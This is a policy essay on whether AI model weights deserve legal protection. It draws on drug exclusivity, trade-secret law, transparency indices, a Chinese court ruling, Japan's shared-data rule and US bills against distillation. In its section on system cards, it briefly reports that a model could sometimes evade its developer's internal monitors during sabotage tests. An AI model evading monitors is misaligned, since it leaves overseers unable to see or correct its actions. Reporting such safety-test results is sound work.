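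Other drugs follow the same pattern. Ten years before generics were due, 7 percent of the drugs gained approval for a new use. The share fell each year after that and was close to zero once generics could enter. But companies increased their work on pills that combine several drugs, which regulators treat as new products with their own protection. This suggests that companies hadn't simply run out of ideas and were investing where they could enforce their rights.

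Medicines suit data exclusivity in other ways. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, so it is usually clear which drug it copies. Rivals may run their own trials, but few do, because trials take years and cost a lot, and because it is hard to justify giving some patients a placebo when an effective drug exists. The exclusive period therefore keeps out nearly all copies, but rivals can still study the molecule and develop a different one.

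### How frontier models differ

Rival AI developers train their own models, and several can reach a similar level within months of each other. Alder is like a drug company whose product competes with several other treatments for the same disease. Keeping out exact copies is worth less to such a company because its customers can switch to another drug. An exclusive period in weights would therefore add less to Alder's expected revenue than data exclusivity adds to a drug company's.

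Frontier models also have short commercial lives, so ten years of protection would be worth little more to Alder than two. The early months could still be valuable, and they would come soon. At a 10 percent discount rate, a dollar earned 20 years into a drug project is worth 15 cents at the project's start, while a dollar earned two years into an AI project is worth 83 cents. A few months of exclusivity that worked immediately might therefore affect an AI developer's plans more than an extra year at the end of a drug's exclusivity affects a drug company's.

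But Alder would probably have to enforce its right in court, which takes too long. Brooktree's dispute with AMD over a chip layout lasted about four years. The United States and the EU have no general approval step for frontier models where an agency could block a copy sooner. Alder would have to find and prove the copying on its own, which is hard when the public can see only the rival model's answers. A broad right in weights could end up like the patent on a new use for metformin, valid but nearly worthless. The EU database right also left enforcement to its owners, and it had no clear effect on production.

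Budish and colleagues add that some inventions need no right because their owners can sell them while keeping them secret. Alder already sells its model while keeping the weights secret. A drug company can't do this, because anyone can analyse a pill and the regulator needs to see the trials.

AI developers might also respond differently to a change in exclusivity. Gaessler and Wagner measured whether companies finished a project, not how fast they worked. A drug company with 50 candidates can drop one, but an AI developer whose future depends on its next model would probably keep going even if it expected a shorter lead. It would be more like the small drug companies, which reacted less.

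### If governments licensed frontier models

Suppose a government required developers to get an agency's approval before releasing a frontier model. Developers would submit their weights, training records and safety tests. If Birch applied to sell Alder's leaked model, the agency could compare the submitted weights with Alder's and refuse. It could also recognise most lightly fine-tuned versions, because their weights would be close to the originals. A narrow right would then be almost as easy to enforce as data exclusivity, at least against companies that needed the agency's approval.

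Protecting only the test results would achieve little. Trials are the most expensive part of developing a drug, but training a frontier model probably costs far more than testing it. The protection also wouldn't stop Cedar. A generic maker can rely on the original trials because its pill is the same, but Cedar's distilled model has different weights and could behave differently, so the agency would want new tests anyway.

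To stop distillation, the agency would have to ask every applicant which other models' answers it had trained on, and check the records. Developers might not know, or might deliberately leave things out. Cedar might not even need to apply, because distilled models are often small and a licensing law that covered only models above a certain size or training cost could exempt them.

Requiring approval would also affect the race directly, by delaying releases and adding costs that large developers could bear more easily than small ones. There might then be fewer developers competing for a larger prize. But an agency that rejected careless work would reduce the reward for rushing. That would weaken the link between racing and disaster in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, though only for harm that follows release, because a developer can also cause harm while it trains a model or uses it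 internally, before it applies for approval.

The agency could reward thorough safety research with longer protection, as drug regulators do for studies in children. An extra three months would mean little to a drug company but could be worth a great deal to Alder. The colchicine case shows why the agency would have to judge whether the research justified the extra protection.

Licensing could also reduce secrecy about safety. A drug regulator can publish trial results during the exclusive period without letting generic makers rely on them, so the originator loses relatively little from publication. An AI agency could publish safety tests on similar terms, but it would have to withhold anything that showed people how to misuse the model. Rivals could still learn from the rest.

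## Trade-secret law and the secrecy of frontier developers

Publishing a model's weights ends their protection as a trade secret, so an AI developer that publishes them loses much more than a drug company does when a regulator publishes the company's trial results. A property right would survive publication, so it might make developers more open, depending on what they are keeping secret and why.

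### When publishing pays

A developer that cares only about profit will publish its weights if the gains from openness, plus whatever it recovers from copiers under the property right, exceed the profit from secrecy. Openness can bring free improvements from outside programmers and attract customers who prefer a model they can inspect and run themselves. To recover anything from a copier, the developer has to notice the copying, prove it, and collect from a company that may be in another country.

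The figures in this example are invented. Suppose Alder earns $100 million from a model it keeps secret. If it published the weights, companies like Birch would sell access to the same model and take $40 million of those sales. Outsiders' improvements would be worth $10 million to Alder, so it would make $70 million instead of $100 million.

Now suppose Alder has a narrow right. It notices 80 percent of the copying, proves 75 percent of what it notices and collects on half of what it proves. It recovers 30 percent of its lost sales, or $12 million, before legal fees. Publishing then brings in $82 million, still less than secrecy would. Even if Alder succeeded 90 percent of the time at every step, publishing would bring in only $99 million. The right changes the decision only when the two options are already close. For example, if outsiders' improvements were worth $30 million, Alder would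 earn $90 million from publishing without the right and $102 million with it.

The right would also make secrecy a little more profitable, because it would cover leaked weights as well as published ones. If the secret file had a 10 percent chance of leaking, and a leak would cost Alder the same $40 million, the right would save Alder an expected $1.2 million.

In practice, Alder's chances of recovery would vary a lot. Alder would easily notice a company that advertised the model by name, but not one that used it internally or sold it under another name. To prove copying, Alder would usually have to compare the two weights files, and Birch would not hand over its file without a court order. Collecting damages would be hardest from a company with no domestic assets. The prospect of heavy damages might still deter some companies from copying the model.

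### When states strengthened trade-secret law

No country has tested how property rights in weights affect openness, but American states have changed their trade-secret laws at different times, and economists have compared the results. Starting in 1981, states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute that strengthened protection more in some states than in others.

Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, built an index of this protection and compared it with American companies' research spending between 1979 and 1998. The Act was associated with 3.2 percent more research spending at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1 percent more at the average maker of computers and office equipment. It was also associated with more spending at larger companies, but makers of soap and of industrial machinery showed no significant change. Frontier developers are more like the companies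 whose spending increased. Still, a 3 percent increase is very small in AI. If the cost of training a frontier model grows 2.4-fold a year, it rises by 3 percent in less than two weeks.

The effect on patents was much larger. In *Secrecy and Patents* (2017), Png found that the Act was associated with 38.6 percent fewer patents. He measured each manufacturer's exposure by averaging the strength of the law across the states where the manufacturer did research. States that adopted the Act early might have differed from the others in ways that also affected patenting, so he used states' adoption of three unrelated uniform laws to isolate the Act's effect. The estimate assumes that those laws did not themselves affect patenting.

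Trade-secret law protects only what a company keeps secret, which explains the direction of the result. Companies that could rely on it more had less reason to patent their inventions and explain how they worked. A company would not lose a property right in its weights by publishing them. But Alder could keep its weights secret and have both kinds of protection.

Trade-secret law also changed for employees. Under the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, a court can stop someone from joining a competitor, even without evidence of theft, if the new job would inevitably lead them to use their old employer's secrets. In *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, Contigiani, Barankay and Hsu (2017) compared the patents of inventors affected by changes in this protection with those of unaffected American inventors, before and after each change. They found that stronger protection for employers harmed innovation.

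They tested several explanations. One was that inventors changed jobs less often and so combined fewer ideas from different companies, but the data did not support it. Companies did seem to keep secret some inventions they would once have patented, so part of the measured decline may be in patenting rather than inventing. The results also fit a third explanation, that inventors try less hard to build a reputation when they can't easily use it to get a job elsewhere.

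That explanation could apply to AI researchers, who have traditionally built their reputations by publishing. A right in weights would not restrict where they work, so it should not discourage them as the inevitable disclosure doctrine did. But it also would not stop them from taking know-how to a competitor. Many leading developers are based in California, whose courts reject the doctrine, so these developers have a reason to limit what their staff know about training methods, with or without a right in weights.

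### When patents became public sooner

The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 created the opposite kind of experiment. Before then, the US patent office kept applications confidential until it granted a patent. The Act brought publication forward by about a year and a half. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) compared US patents with "twin" European patents that the Act did not affect.

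After the change, later inventors cited the US patents more often and sooner. Overlap increased between distant but related patents and decreased between very similar ones. This suggests that inventors borrowed more from other fields and duplicated less of their competitors' work. Inventors also abandoned fewer applications.

Research spending rose too. Companies that had faced long waits for patents in their field had the most to learn from earlier publication. Hegde and colleagues estimate that companies with one standard deviation more exposure to these delays increased their research spending by 4 percent after the Act. Png found a similar increase from stronger secrecy. The two results are compatible because a company can benefit both from keeping its own secrets and from learning those of other companies.

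Early publication can even help the company that publishes. *Early Disclosure and Patent Value* (Kadowaki and Nagaoka, 2024) points out that publishing early establishes sooner who had an invention first, which strengthens that inventor's claim. Alder would get no such benefit from publishing its weights, because a right against copying doesn't depend on who was first.

For AI, the patent evidence suggests that publishing training methods would speed up the race. Developers would spend less money repeating each other's failed experiments, which would lower k, the cost of research in the race formula. A property right that did lead developers to publish their methods could therefore speed up development through openness as well as through a larger prize. Anyone who wants a slower race has reason to prefer openness about safety to openness about training methods.

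Information that outsiders need to oversee safety is hard to separate completely from information that would help competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose more about models they use only inside the company, including for AI research. It accepts that this could intensify the race but considers the risk minimal, because regulators and other outsiders would be better able to oversee safety. That seems reasonable for test results and descriptions of safeguards, but it would be less convincing for a detailed account of how a model speeds up research.

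### What developers keep secret now

OpenAI has published less about its models as they have become more capable. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), the company released a long research paper on GPT-3, but its technical report on GPT-4 left out the architecture and the amount of computing used in training. Information about later models is scattered across launch posts, web pages and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests.

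*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as the size of their training data. The average score fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 40 in 2025.

Companies' behaviour changed less than that fall suggests, because fifty-five of the questions were new, others had become stricter, and the group of companies was different. But some of the decline was real. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it stopped doing so. The number of companies that submitted reports about themselves also fell, from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025.

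The table shows the percentage of questions on each topic that five leading developers answered adequately. DeepSeek and Meta had published the weights of the models in question, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not.

| Topic | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Meta | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How they acquired training data | 25 | 33 | 8 | 17 | 33 | 31 |
| Size and content of training data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
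| Computing used in training | 0 | 11 | 0 | 44 | 22 | 26 |
| The model's design and origins | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38 |
| Risks | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Safeguards in the model | 80 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 37 |

Publishing weights evidently doesn't make a company open about everything else. DeepSeek and Meta revealed more about their models' design than the others, but they disclosed less about risks and safeguards than Anthropic and OpenAI. The scores also reflect how much effort the companies put into reporting, since Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports, while Wan and colleagues had to collect public information about Anthropic and DeepSeek.

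IBM, which also publishes its weights, scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's openness depends mainly on its own choices. How much it could lose by disclosing probably matters too. IBM estimated that its model had cost $10 million, far less than a frontier model, so it had less to lose by explaining how it built the model. Developers disclosed the least about training compute for the models that probably used the most.

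System cards from 2026 show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports extensive safety results, some of them unwelcome. For example, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. But the section on data and training is a few general sentences, with no model size, architecture or amount of computing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

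### Which secrets a right could open up

A narrow right would reduce a developer's losses from publishing its weights, but not from publishing its training recipe, which the right would not cover. Alder would reveal some of its methods even if it published only the weights, because others need to know the model's architecture to run it. Even perfect enforcement against copiers would not compensate Alder for what competitors learned by studying the model.

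Companies that publish their models' weights rarely publish the training data and code as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of 16 notable open releases included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium did release a model's weights, data and training code, but it had trained the model on public supercomputers and was not trying to protect a commercial lead.

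Safety results are different because developers already publish many of them without a right in weights. A rival gains little from learning how often Alder's model refuses dangerous requests. Some results could help a rival or an attacker, such as a precise description of how testers defeated the model's safeguards, but a right against copying weights would not make those safer to publish. Companies may also fear that customers harmed by a model will use its published risk tests against them in court. According to Wan and colleagues, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested their models for risks before release and published the results with the model.

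### Making disclosure a condition

A right that also covered unpublished work, as the EU database right does, would not require Alder to publish anything. A legislature could instead limit the right to published weights. Alder would then have to publish its weights to get any extra protection.

It could also demand the training recipe in exchange, as patent law does for inventions. But Alder could turn down the offer. In the version of the example where publishing is barely more profitable, Alder makes $102 million by publishing with the right and $100 million through secrecy. If competitors could use the recipe to take another $20 million of its sales, publishing would bring in only $82 million, and Alder would keep everything secret. Requiring the recipe, the strictest condition, would therefore attract mainly developers with few secrets worth keeping. Deposit rules like those for chip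 layouts and plants would raise the same problem if the deposited material became public while competitors could still use it.

How much developers disclose would depend heavily on the wording of the condition. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a company can disclose this way. Companies report sizes only in broad ranges, and OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text, a token being a word or part of a word. It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. When asked for the most relevant websites it had collected data from, OpenAI listed types of site, such as "legal and government resources", without naming any sites.

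The summary still contains some useful information. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it used three of its earlier models to generate training data for Astra. It did so because the law required a summary, and it received no exclusive right in return. If legislators mainly want to know more about training data or safety, they can require disclosure directly.

### Why developers would stay secretive anyway

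Security laws give developers another reason to guard their weights. Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). Its main duty concerning weights begins in January 2028, when large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other subjects, how they protect unreleased weights (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core requirements as substantially the same as those in California and New York.

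The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill that became law, defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company that violates its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. These penalties are small for such companies, though they could also lose customers if a violation is publicised.

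The bill does not ban open-weight releases, since the security duty covers only unreleased weights. It also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, and to pay for an independent audit each year. Developers may remove trade secrets from the published documents if they explain what kind of information they removed and why, but the auditor can see the full versions. A property right in weights would leave most of these redactions in place, because the redactions would mainly protect methods and security measures. Legislators could, however, offer the right only to developers who published their safety results in full.

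Developers can usually describe their security without weakening it. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies disclosed measures against theft of their weights, and they believe that this level of detail does little or no harm to security.

Fear of misuse is a stronger reason to keep the weights themselves secret. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public but limited Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners that defend critical software. Anthropic says the two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone who downloaded Fable 5's weights could therefore run the model without those safeguards. OpenAI has begun encrypting saved copies of Astra because of the model's hacking ability. A property right would let these companies sue a business that resold their weights, but they still could not recall the file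 from a criminal who had already downloaded it.

Copyright lawsuits also discourage disclosure. Wan and colleagues think such lawsuits help explain why companies reveal so little about their training data, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A detailed list of sources would show authors and publishers whether they had a claim. Published weights could also help them, because their experts could test the model for memorised passages without the filters developers add to their own services. A right in weights would give Alder a claim against Birch, but it would not give Alder a defence if authors sued it for using their books.

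## The Chinese ruling that protected a model's parameters, and Japan's rule for shared data

Some models run on customers' phones instead of the developer's servers. A skilled engineer can extract the weights from the app, so they are not fully secret even though the developer hasn't published them. In 2025 a Chinese court ruled against a company that had probably copied a competitor's model in this way. The court recognised no property right in the model and relied on a general rule against unfair competition. Japan has a more detailed rule for data that companies share with selected customers.

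### How the court compared two cartoon filters

On 15 June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, launched a filter that turned users' faces into cartoon characters in real time. Douyin had trained the model behind the filter on artists' drawings matched with pictures of real people. Seven weeks later a company called Yiruike added a very similar filter to its own app, B612. Douyin sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and asked for more than 5 million yuan.

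The court had experts compare the two models, according to 中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室's *科技法治典型案例集*, an official Beijing collection of technology cases. The filters produced the same overall style, similar details and similar flaws. The models also closely matched in structure, resolution and the data for their convolutional layers, which pick out patterns in an image. Yiruike said an outside contractor had developed its filter independently, but could not produce adequate records of the work. Yiruike could also have obtained Douyin's model from the app. The court therefore found it highly probable that Yiruike had used Douyin's model.

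The trial court awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan and another 100,000 for costs, about $220,000 in total. It dismissed Douyin's other claims, including its request for an order to stop the infringement. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the decision on 31 March 2025.

A match between the learned weights would have been stronger evidence. In *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数*, a law journal article on protecting parameters as property, Liao (廖, 2026) points out that the "parameters" the court listed included the number of channels in a layer and the size of the grid that scans the image. Engineers choose these settings before training, so two developers who start from the same public design can share them without copying. The shared flaws are more suspicious, but Yiruike could have reproduced them through distillation, by training its own model on pictures from Douyin's filter. Liao cites a technical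 commentator who suspects it did. If so, China's first ruling against copying a model's parameters penalised distillation instead.

### Why copyright failed and unfair competition law succeeded

The appeal court held that Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law protected the model but copyright did not (National Law Review, *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, 2025). Liao's own explanation of why copyright doesn't fit resembles Henderson and Lemley's argument about American law that the training process, not a human author, sets the parameters. Trade-secret law also fit poorly, because Douyin had distributed the model to users' phones and Chinese law allows reverse engineering of products obtained through public channels.

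Article 2 is a general clause that requires businesses to compete honestly and follow business ethics. National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) translates a summary of the appeal court's reasoning. The court reasoned that Douyin had a competitive interest that the law should protect, because it had invested heavily in developing the model, which brought it users and income. Yiruike had saved the time and cost of drawing training data and training a model, which the court considered a breach of accepted ethics in the AI industry. The two filters also served similar users in similar ways, so Yiruike's filter took users away from Douyin's.

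The ruling therefore protects a competitive advantage that a company has gained by investing. Unlike the EU database right, it sets no term and lists no exceptions. Liao objects that the court treated almost any unauthorised use as unethical, which gives developers something close to an absolute right. If Yiruike extracted the model from an app it had lawfully obtained, software copyright law would treat this as legitimate reverse engineering. The American chip law, unlike the ruling, states what a competitor may copy for study and what it may then sell.

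### Independent training, fine-tuning and distillation

The ruling does not forbid anyone from training a similar model independently. In its casebook summary, the Beijing High Court warns against using Article 2 too broadly and says courts should accept "reasonable similarity" that results from public research, lawful improvements or real differences in function. But a developer may have to prove that it worked independently, which Yiruike could not do.

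The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, applied similar reasoning in a trade-secret case on 25 December 2025. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (Wu and Zheng [吴 and 郑], 2026), a law firm's review of three AI cases, describes a company that spent 17 months developing a model to recognise where a reader's fingertip is pointing. Its former technology chief founded a competitor, and several of its engineers joined him. Within two months the competitor was supplying a similar product. The court held that such speed was implausible without copying and required the competitor to prove where its technology came from. The competitor did not, so the court held it liable for taking the first company's training code and nearly a million labelled images. Inferring copying from speed will become less reliable if AI agents let honest developers do the same work in weeks.

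The law on fine-tuned models is less settled. Yiruike argued that Douyin's own model came from open-source software and that Douyin had trained it unlawfully. The court rejected both arguments for lack of proof, so it did not decide how much a developer must add to an open-weight model to gain protection, or whether unlawful training rules out protection. A company that adapts a copied model for an unrelated purpose might also avoid liability under Article 2. If someone turned Douyin's cartoon model into one that analyses medical scans, Douyin would struggle to show that it had lost users.

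An earlier case about speech recordings suggests that Article 2 can help developers who publish their weights. A company collected 1,505 hours of spoken Mandarin and released 200 hours under an open-source licence. Another company offered those 200 hours as a free download to attract users to its website. Wu and Zheng explain that the appeal court found no trade secret, because the owner had published the recordings, but still held that ignoring the licence was unfair competition. The owner received 100,000 yuan plus costs. If Alder published its weights for non-commercial use only, it might have a similar claim against Birch, even if Birch had never accepted the licence.

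No Chinese ruling has yet settled whether distillation is unfair competition. The law firm Han Kun (2026) notes that the 2025 revision of China's unfair competition law bars companies from obtaining or using others' lawful data by improper means, such as bypassing technical protections. Cedar might break this rule if it evaded Alder's limits on collecting answers, but a court would first have to accept that the answers were Alder's data. Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to evade its own limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

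### How courts and regulators have used the ruling

In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court chose the Douyin case as one of eight "typical cases", which it publishes so that courts throughout China apply the law consistently. *The Evolving China’s Judicial Practice in Anti-Unfair Competition* (Xu, 2025) describes the case as establishing that model structures and parameters can be protected. *Beijing intellectual property court highlights landmark cases to bolster tech innovation* (Cao, 2026) reports that the Beijing court also included the case in a list of ten significant cases in April 2026, and that the court's vice-president said the case had filled a regulatory gap.

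There is little sign yet of a wave of similar claims. National Law Review's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026) lists five AI cases that China's market regulator handled, and none concerned copied weights. Two involved websites that imitated the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and another involved an engineer who downloaded almost 16 gigabytes of his employer's code.

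### A proposed ten-year right

Liao considers Article 2 a temporary solution and proposes a new ten-year exclusive right. It would belong to the developer who trained the model and cover both taking the parameters and using them, including in fine-tuned versions. A company that substantially improved an existing model would own its improvement. Researchers could reverse engineer models for scientific study, evaluation and safety testing. The right would not cover distillation unless it reconstructed the actual parameters.

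To show why developers need this right, Liao compares the estimated $8.5 million cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with the less than $2,000 it takes to extract its parameter matrix. The comparison overstates the danger, because the $2,000 figure comes from an experiment that concerned only part of the model. Copying a full model is cheap once it has leaked, but the experiment does not show that outsiders can obtain the full model for so little.

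Liao chose ten years because companies often keep using a model long after newer ones appear. The later years of the term would mainly affect older models that other companies want to adapt.

### Japan's rule for shared data

Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act has protected data shared with limited access since 2019. The rule covers data that a company supplies to specific recipients as part of its business, accumulates electronically in a significant amount, and protects with access controls such as passwords. Paying subscribers count as specific recipients even if anyone can subscribe. The rule doesn't cover data that anyone can obtain freely, and trade secrets have their own rules. *限定提供データに関する指針* (2019), a guideline from the economy ministry (METI), explains these conditions with examples.

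The rule forbids obtaining such data by theft, fraud or other improper means. It also forbids recipients to misuse data in breach of their duties for improper gain or to harm the supplier. Anyone who acquires data knowing that another person took it improperly also breaks the rule. A person who learns this only after acquiring the data may keep using it but generally may not pass it on, except as their original purchase allows.

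Trained models can qualify, because METI lists them among the information that the rule can protect. Suppose Alder sends its weights to 50 hospitals through a password-protected site. If a hospital employee sold the file to Birch, and Birch knew that the employee had no right to sell it, Alder could sue both. But if Alder offered the model only as an online service, the hospitals would receive answers but not the weights, so Alder would have to rely on trade-secret law. The rule would not protect weights that anyone could download freely.

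METI treats job listings on a website with free registration as limited access, so weights that require registration might also qualify. Japan's rule would suit a release like Meta's first Llama model, which Meta offered only to approved researchers before it leaked. Douyin would probably have lost under this rule, because it distributed its model in a widely available app and METI does not count copy protection alone as access control.

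Training a model on improperly obtained data breaks the Japanese rule, but selling that model does not if the model differs enough from the data. The rule would therefore give Alder little protection against Cedar's finished model. Cedar might break the rule by stealing a stored collection of answers, but probably not by asking questions and collecting new answers.

| Conduct | Article 2 in China | Japan's shared-data rule | Liao's proposed right |
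|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor extracts a model from a free phone app | Forbidden in the Douyin case | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Birch knowingly buys weights leaked by a licensed customer | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A company uses copied weights in an unrelated product | Unsettled | Forbidden if it knew of the improper taking and the weights qualify | Forbidden |
| Cedar trains on Alder's answers | Unsettled | Usually allowed | Allowed |
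| A developer trains a similar model independently | Allowed, but it may need records | Allowed | Allowed |

The Japanese rule allows injunctions and damages but not criminal penalties. METI explains that legislators did not want to deter businesses from using data while there were still few cases to guide them. METI kept that explanation when it revised the guideline in 2024.

In 2017 a Japanese government committee on "new information goods" considered protecting trained models as well as data. The law that followed regulated conduct and created no property right in either. METI's *産業構造審議会知的財産分科会 第２６回不正競争防止小委員会議事録* (2024) records Hisamichi Okamura, who chaired the ministry's committee on unfair competition, defending this approach. He compared property-like rights to a butcher's cleaver, too heavy for some jobs, and argued that rules about conduct can be more flexible.

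### What rules against unfair copying do to a race

The Douyin case suggests that such rules do little to increase the reward for being first. The final ruling came more than four and a half years after Yiruike launched its filter. At a 10 percent discount rate, paying 1.6 million yuan at the time of the ruling was equivalent to paying about 1 million at launch. A competitor that expected to save several million yuan by copying would still have saved more than it paid.

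Courts could award much more for copying a frontier model. In another of the eight typical cases, the Supreme People's Court ordered defendants to pay 166 million yuan for taking compressor designs and software. But damages paid years later may not restore a lead that lasts only months. In the race formula, V (the value of winning) would rise only a little, and L (the value of losing) would fall mainly for developers who had planned to copy.

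The effect on research costs is also probably small for developers who keep good records, because training software can log most of the work automatically. Uncertainty could be a bigger burden, because a company that doesn't know how much of an open-weight model it may reuse might avoid lawful projects. A small company would also find it harder to pay for legal advice or a lawsuit. A clear, narrow right might interfere less with research than a vague rule that courts interpret broadly.

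Unlike patents, claims of unfair competition are also hard to collect and trade. Alder cannot register its interest under Article 2 or exchange it for access to a rival's models. Under such a rule, large developers therefore have less reason to accumulate rights as bargaining tools, as chip companies did with patents.

### Open weights after the Douyin ruling

Chinese developers released open-weight models both before and after the ruling. According to figures Liao cites, users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 600 million times by November 2025 and had made over 170,000 models from them. These totals include downloads from before the ruling, so they do not show whether releases increased afterwards.

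Even if releases had increased after the ruling, a before-and-after comparison could not show that the ruling was the cause. DeepSeek became so popular in early 2025 that many websites imitated it, which gave other Chinese developers a separate reason to publish their weights. Developers may also have paid little attention to the ruling because it concerned a cartoon filter. A better test would compare developers that could easily sue copiers in Chinese courts with similar developers that could not, but DeepSeek's success may have affected the two groups differently.

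## United States measures against distillation, and how much copying matters at the frontier

American developers accuse several of China's leading open-weight developers of distilling their closed models. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo complaining that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on models from OpenAI and other companies, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Members of Congress have since proposed two bills against distillation, while some investors and commentators want the government to permit it. The effect of either policy on the AI race depends on how much copying harms the leading developers, and there is little evidence about that.

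### The allegations and the replies

Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (each a question and the model's answer) with its model Claude. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a June letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, and ThePrint reports an even higher count.

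| Company Anthropic accuses | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba, June letter | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba, later count | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding the rows together would count some exchanges twice. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what a developer gained, because worked solutions to hard programming problems can teach a model far more than the same number of routine answers. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report, yet OpenAI singled it out.

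Even a very large collection of answers costs little. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, gives a price of $30 per million tokens for Sol, a competitor of Moonshot's Kimi K3. At that price, if the average answer contained 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would have cost about $1 million and the 151 million about $9 million, excluding the cost of the questions. The larger collection would make up about 3 percent of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. If Alder, the imaginary developer, won a lawsuit but recovered only the price of its answers, the award would hardly deter a rival like Cedar.

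The figures come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. The US government has made similar accusations. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency jointly warned about distillation attacks. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a common and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself, since developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but it objects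 to competitors distilling models without permission.

Some Americans see a double standard. On 1 September the US Justice Department argued, in a copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, that training on copyrighted text is fair use. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) contrasts this argument with the warning that the security agencies issued about a week later. One could defend both positions by arguing that Cedar's model competes directly with Alder's, while a chatbot doesn't usually replace a newspaper. But publishers fear that chatbots will take their readers too.

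### What the two bills would do

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283, would punish foreign distillers with sanctions. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of State would have to assess which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, and the State Department would publish their names. A committee of government agencies would vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and the President could freeze any of their property under American control.

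Under the bill, training a model on another model's answers counts as an attack if the developer got around access controls, used false credentials, or merely broke terms of service that forbid it. Alder could therefore decide, through its terms, which foreign companies risked sanctions. But the definition concerns querying a model, so it probably wouldn't cover Birch, which copied a leaked file. A narrow right in weights would do the reverse, stopping Birch but not Cedar.

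H.R. 8283 applies only to foreigners. It names China and Russia as countries of concern but covers any foreign company that carries out an attack, so a French or Canadian developer could face sanctions. If Cedar were American, the bill could not be used to sanction it. The bill protects only closed models with American owners, so it does not protect developers that publish their weights.

The version that Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced would require the agencies to vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List within 210 days of the bill becoming law but, oddly, only companies that the government identifies after its first assessment. If that assessment took the full 180 days, the required vote would cover only companies identified in the following 30 days.

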